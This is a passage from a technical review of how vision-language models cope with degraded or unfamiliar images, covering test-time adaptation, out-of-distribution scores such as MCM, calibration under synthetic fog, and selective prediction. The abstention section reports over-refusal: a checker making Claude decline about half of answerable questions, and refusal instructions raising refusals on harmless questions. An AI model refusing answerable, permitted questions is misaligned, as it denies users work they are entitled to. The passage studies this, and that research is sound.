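Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 added 15 points of accuracy, while TPT added about 2.5 points to either model and took 50 times as long as using no adaptation. Even with labels and better prompts, ResNet-50 was almost 9 points less accurate than ViT-B/16 without adaptation. The larger CLIP model in the WiSE-FT study was much more accurate on shifted images than ViT-B/16, even before fine-tuning.

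A developer who can run a larger model should therefore usually try that before TPT. They can then add a cache or better prompts with little overhead, since these also helped the stronger encoder. Adaptation is more attractive when the device cannot hold a larger model, or when someone already checks some answers and can supply labels.

The choice of model also mattered more than the special training in the Robust-U1 study. On MMMB, another of the study's benchmarks, BAGEL without any extra training scored 9.3 points higher than Gemma3-4B under the strongest degradation. Robust-U1's training added another 4.7 points, but its restoration step makes each answer take about 30 times as long as a standard model's.

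## Can a model recognise inputs it cannot handle?

No model can classify some images, such as a photograph in which fog completely hides a road sign. The safest response to such an image is to decline to answer or to pass it to a person. To do so, a system may have to solve any of three problems. It may need to notice that an image shows none of the classes it knows, such as a parking sign when the only options are "stop" and "give way". It may need to notice a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a stop sign in fog. Or it may need to predict that its answer is probably wrong, whatever the reason.

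A method that solves one problem can fail at another. A detector of unknown classes may reject a foggy stop sign that the model would have classified correctly. It may also accept the Japanese stop sign, which the model misclassifies with high confidence as a give-way sign.

### Comparing an image with every class name

To detect unknown classes, a system gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. In the zero-shot version of the task, as *NegRefine* (2025) defines it, the system has only CLIP and the names of the known classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced a simple score for this, maximum concept matching (MCM). It compares the image with all K class names, applies a softmax to the similarities s and takes the highest value:

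$$S_{\text{MCM}}=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the known classes are "beagle", "basset hound" and "teapot". The table shows the scores of three images at two temperatures τ. The lower temperature is close to the value CLIP learns in training.

| Image | Similarities, highest first | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.356 | over 0.999 |
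| Beagle | 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 | 0.345 | 0.731 |
| Tree (unknown class) | 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.338 | 0.787 |

The scores at τ = 1 are close together, but only their order matters, because the threshold can lie anywhere between them. A threshold of 0.34 accepts the teapot and the beagle and rejects the tree. No threshold can do this at τ = 0.01, because the tree scores higher than the beagle. At a low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two classes, which is small for a beagle when "basset hound" is on the list. At a high temperature, it depends on the gap between the top class and the average class.

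Ming and colleagues prove that softmax with a high enough temperature accepts no more unknown images than the highest similarity alone would, if unknown images are about equally similar to most class names. For a test with 100 classes, they estimate that the temperature must exceed 0.65, which their choice of 1 does. This estimate is sensitive to the threshold, because lowering it from about 0.011 to 0.0105 would raise the minimum temperature to 1.25. Their measurements support the choice better, since in the same test the softmax at τ = 1 cut the share of accepted unknown images by 22.6 percentage points, and τ = 10 worked about as well.

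The next table shows how many unknown images MCM accepted when the threshold kept 95% of the known ones. The unknown images showed nature, places and textures.

| Known classes | Number of classes | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 196 | 0.1% |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 1.7% |
| Dishes | 101 | 1.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 10 | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | 32.6% |
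| ImageNet, all classes | 1,000 | 42.7% |

Unfamiliar images are easy to detect when the known classes are all of one kind. If they are all cars, for example, a forest looks like none of them. Detection is harder with ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any picture resembles one of them. It is also harder when the unfamiliar images come from classes similar to the known ones. With ten known ImageNet classes, MCM wrongly accepted 5.0% of images from 20 related classes, such as wolves when "dog" was known, compared with 0.3% of unrelated images.

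Training a classifier on labelled images can make a model better or worse at detecting unknown images, depending on the score used. A linear classifier on the features of a larger CLIP model raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. Using its highest probability as the score accepted 53.7% of unknown images, compared with 38.2% for MCM. But with the same classifier, the energy score, which uses the size of the class scores before the softmax, accepted 29.4%. MCM's main advantage is therefore that it needs no labelled images.

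MCM works poorly for other decisions. When Jiang and colleagues used it to choose which images a model should adapt to, it was not much better than guessing.

### Adding unrelated words

These figures are from 2022. Many later methods also give the model negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes, so that an unknown image can match one of them. The score is then the share of probability that goes to the names of the known classes.

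Suppose the list for the tree photograph also includes "forest", with a similarity of 0.28. At τ = 0.01, the known names together get only 0.3% of the probability, so the system rejects the image. If the teapot image has a similarity of 0.22 to "forest", the known names keep over 99.9% of the probability. A low temperature now works well because "forest" competes directly with the class names for probability.

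A long list will sometimes contain a word that happens to match a known image. The NegLabel method therefore splits the words into random groups, so an accidental match affects only one group's score (*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

Similar classes remain difficult because of how the words are chosen. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within images, uses a language model to generate candidate words and keeps those least similar to the known classes. It discards words such as "school bus" and "sofa" because they overlap with known categories. By the same rule, a system with "dog" as a known class might discard "wolf", and a photograph of a wolf would then match "dog" best. Keeping "wolf" would flag more wolves as unknown but also reject some huskies. EOE, a method described in the survey by Dong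 and colleagues, uses a language model to name likely unknown classes, but someone still has to decide how similar those names may be to the known classes.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

To predict its own errors, a model needs confidence that falls when its answers get worse. The usual measure of calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin B:

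$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives all its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. If it gets 90% right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In both cases it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

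Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence in their answers about corrupted images. Calibration error generally rose as the corruption became more severe, most clearly on difficult questions. However, the main tests had only 36 easy questions and 29 difficult ones. BENCH-C, the test of unstable answers, showed that confidence can become less closely matched to correctness even when accuracy does not fall.

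The clearest newer results come from Fauzan and Surya's *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026). They added synthetic fog to photographs and asked five small models to identify a marked object from four options. They specified the fog by visibility in metres, calculated from an estimate of each scene's depth, rather than by numbered severity levels. The table gives results in per cent for Qwen3-VL-2B. Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how confident it is. The last two columns come from separate runs that added an option to decline.

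| Visibility | Accuracy | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 62.5 m | 97 | 99 | 95 | 8 | 1 |
| 15.6 m | 74 | 91 | 93 | 44 | 19 |
| 7.8 m | 38 | 82 | 90 | 85 | 53 |
| 3.9 m | 25 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 66 |

At a visibility of 3.9 metres, the model's predictions were no better than guesses, yet its confidence was still 90%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.56 at the shortest visibility, about 2 metres. The results also suggest why fog seems harmless in many corruption tests. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five fog levels of ImageNet-C correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, where these models still did well. These distances depend on depth estimates that nobody checked for these photographs.

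Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, concludes that token confidence detects errors much better than stated confidence. On clean food photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence 0.49, but the model got 99 of 100 answers right, so both figures depend on a single error. The results under strong motion blur are better evidence, with 0.96 for token confidence and 0.57 for stated confidence, although the blur caused only seven errors. In very dark images, accuracy fell to 22% and neither kind of confidence detected errors well.

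Calibrating a model's confidence on clean images can worsen its calibration on degraded ones. Ferdous rescaled a model's confidence to fit clean photographs, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on those images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on very dark images. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean images, with about 90% confidence and 99% accuracy, so the correction raised its confidence on all images, including the dark ones, where it was already overconfident.

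Adapting a model can also harm its calibration, as with test-time prompt tuning. Few-shot training carries a similar risk because a classifier can easily fit every example. Suppose there are two classes and the right one scores 2 higher before the softmax, which gives it a probability of 88%. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 98% and cuts the training loss from 0.13 to 0.02 without changing any answer. Higher confidence therefore reduces the training loss even when accuracy on new images stays the same.

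### Do multimodal language models decline to answer?

A multimodal language model can also say that it cannot answer. GPT-4o often did so when medical images were missing, while other models described the missing images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested this more broadly with 2,079 questions, about half of them made unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image. The table gives results in per cent for the 553 questions based on MMMU, a set of college-level problems. The "warning" is an instruction that stresses the consequences of wrong answers. The "checker" is a second copy of the model that reviews each answer and can withdraw it. The middle column is calculated from the published rates.

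| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | about 0 | 1.2 |
| Claude with warning | 59.7 | about 5 | 41.7 |
| Claude with checker | 38.2 | about 50 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 | about 1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 with warning | 61.8 | about 11 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 with checker | 53.6 | about 22 | 61.7 |

Without special instructions, both models answered nearly every unanswerable question. The warning helped Claude with little downside. The checker caught many more unanswerable questions, but it made Claude decline half of the answerable ones.

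Claude recognised faulty questions more often than faulty images. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of the questions that researchers had rewritten to ask for unavailable information, compared with 43.3% when they had blurred, darkened or partly covered the image and 26.2% when they had masked or cropped out the relevant part. Even these rates may be too high, because Madhusudhan and colleagues removed altered questions that two checking models both answered, and those models belonged to the same families as the tested models.

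The wording of the instruction also matters. In the fog test, Qwen3-VL-2B declined more often when the option mentioned the unclear image than when it was just "I don't know". But at 15.6 metres, the model chose the more specific option for 44% of the questions, although it got only 26% wrong when it had to answer. It therefore declined at least 18% of the questions despite being able to answer them correctly. Another model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, chose this option for 96% of the clear images.

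A model may refuse a question without having noticed that evidence is missing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on *MoHoBench* (2025), a set of questions that nobody can answer from the images. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. But telling them to refuse only harmful requests also raised refusals by 10 to 13 points in the smallest model, although the questions were harmless. A model that refused every question would get a perfect refusal rate on *MoHoBench*, so tests of abstention need answerable questions as well.

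### Choosing a threshold

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes the usual way to use confidence, called selective prediction. The system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all inputs}},\qquad \text{selective risk}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answers given}}$$

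To choose a confidence threshold, a user needs labelled images like those the system will receive. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.8, the system answers 900 of 1,000 such images and gets 45 wrong, a risk of 5%. At 0.9, it answers 700 and gets 14 wrong, a risk of 2%. A user who can tolerate 2% would choose 0.9 and have a person handle the remaining 30%. The measured risk has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the user should confirm it on a second set of labelled images.

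A shift in the inputs can invalidate a confidence threshold without warning. Qwen3-VL-2B was wrong on only 1% of the clear photographs, so a threshold of 0.9 would look very safe. But when fog or simulated water reduced visibility to 15.6 metres or less, only 45% of its answers with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

The risk can also rise because unknown classes become more common. The MCM threshold for all of ImageNet accepts 95% of known images and 42.7% of unknown ones. Unknown classes therefore make up 0.5% of the accepted images when they are 1% of the input, and 10% when they are 20% of the input. The classifier gets every accepted image from an unknown class wrong.

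Confidence thresholds don't transfer well between tasks. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The best rule on the MMMU questions was to withhold answers rated 1, but on questions about long documents it was to withhold all answers rated 4 or lower.

Fauzan, Surya and Ferdous all recommend checking the image before the model answers. In the fog test, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 92% of the time when visibility was 31 metres, so sending images with lower visibility to a person would have prevented most of its errors. Neither study tested such a check, and it would not catch a clear photograph of an unknown class.
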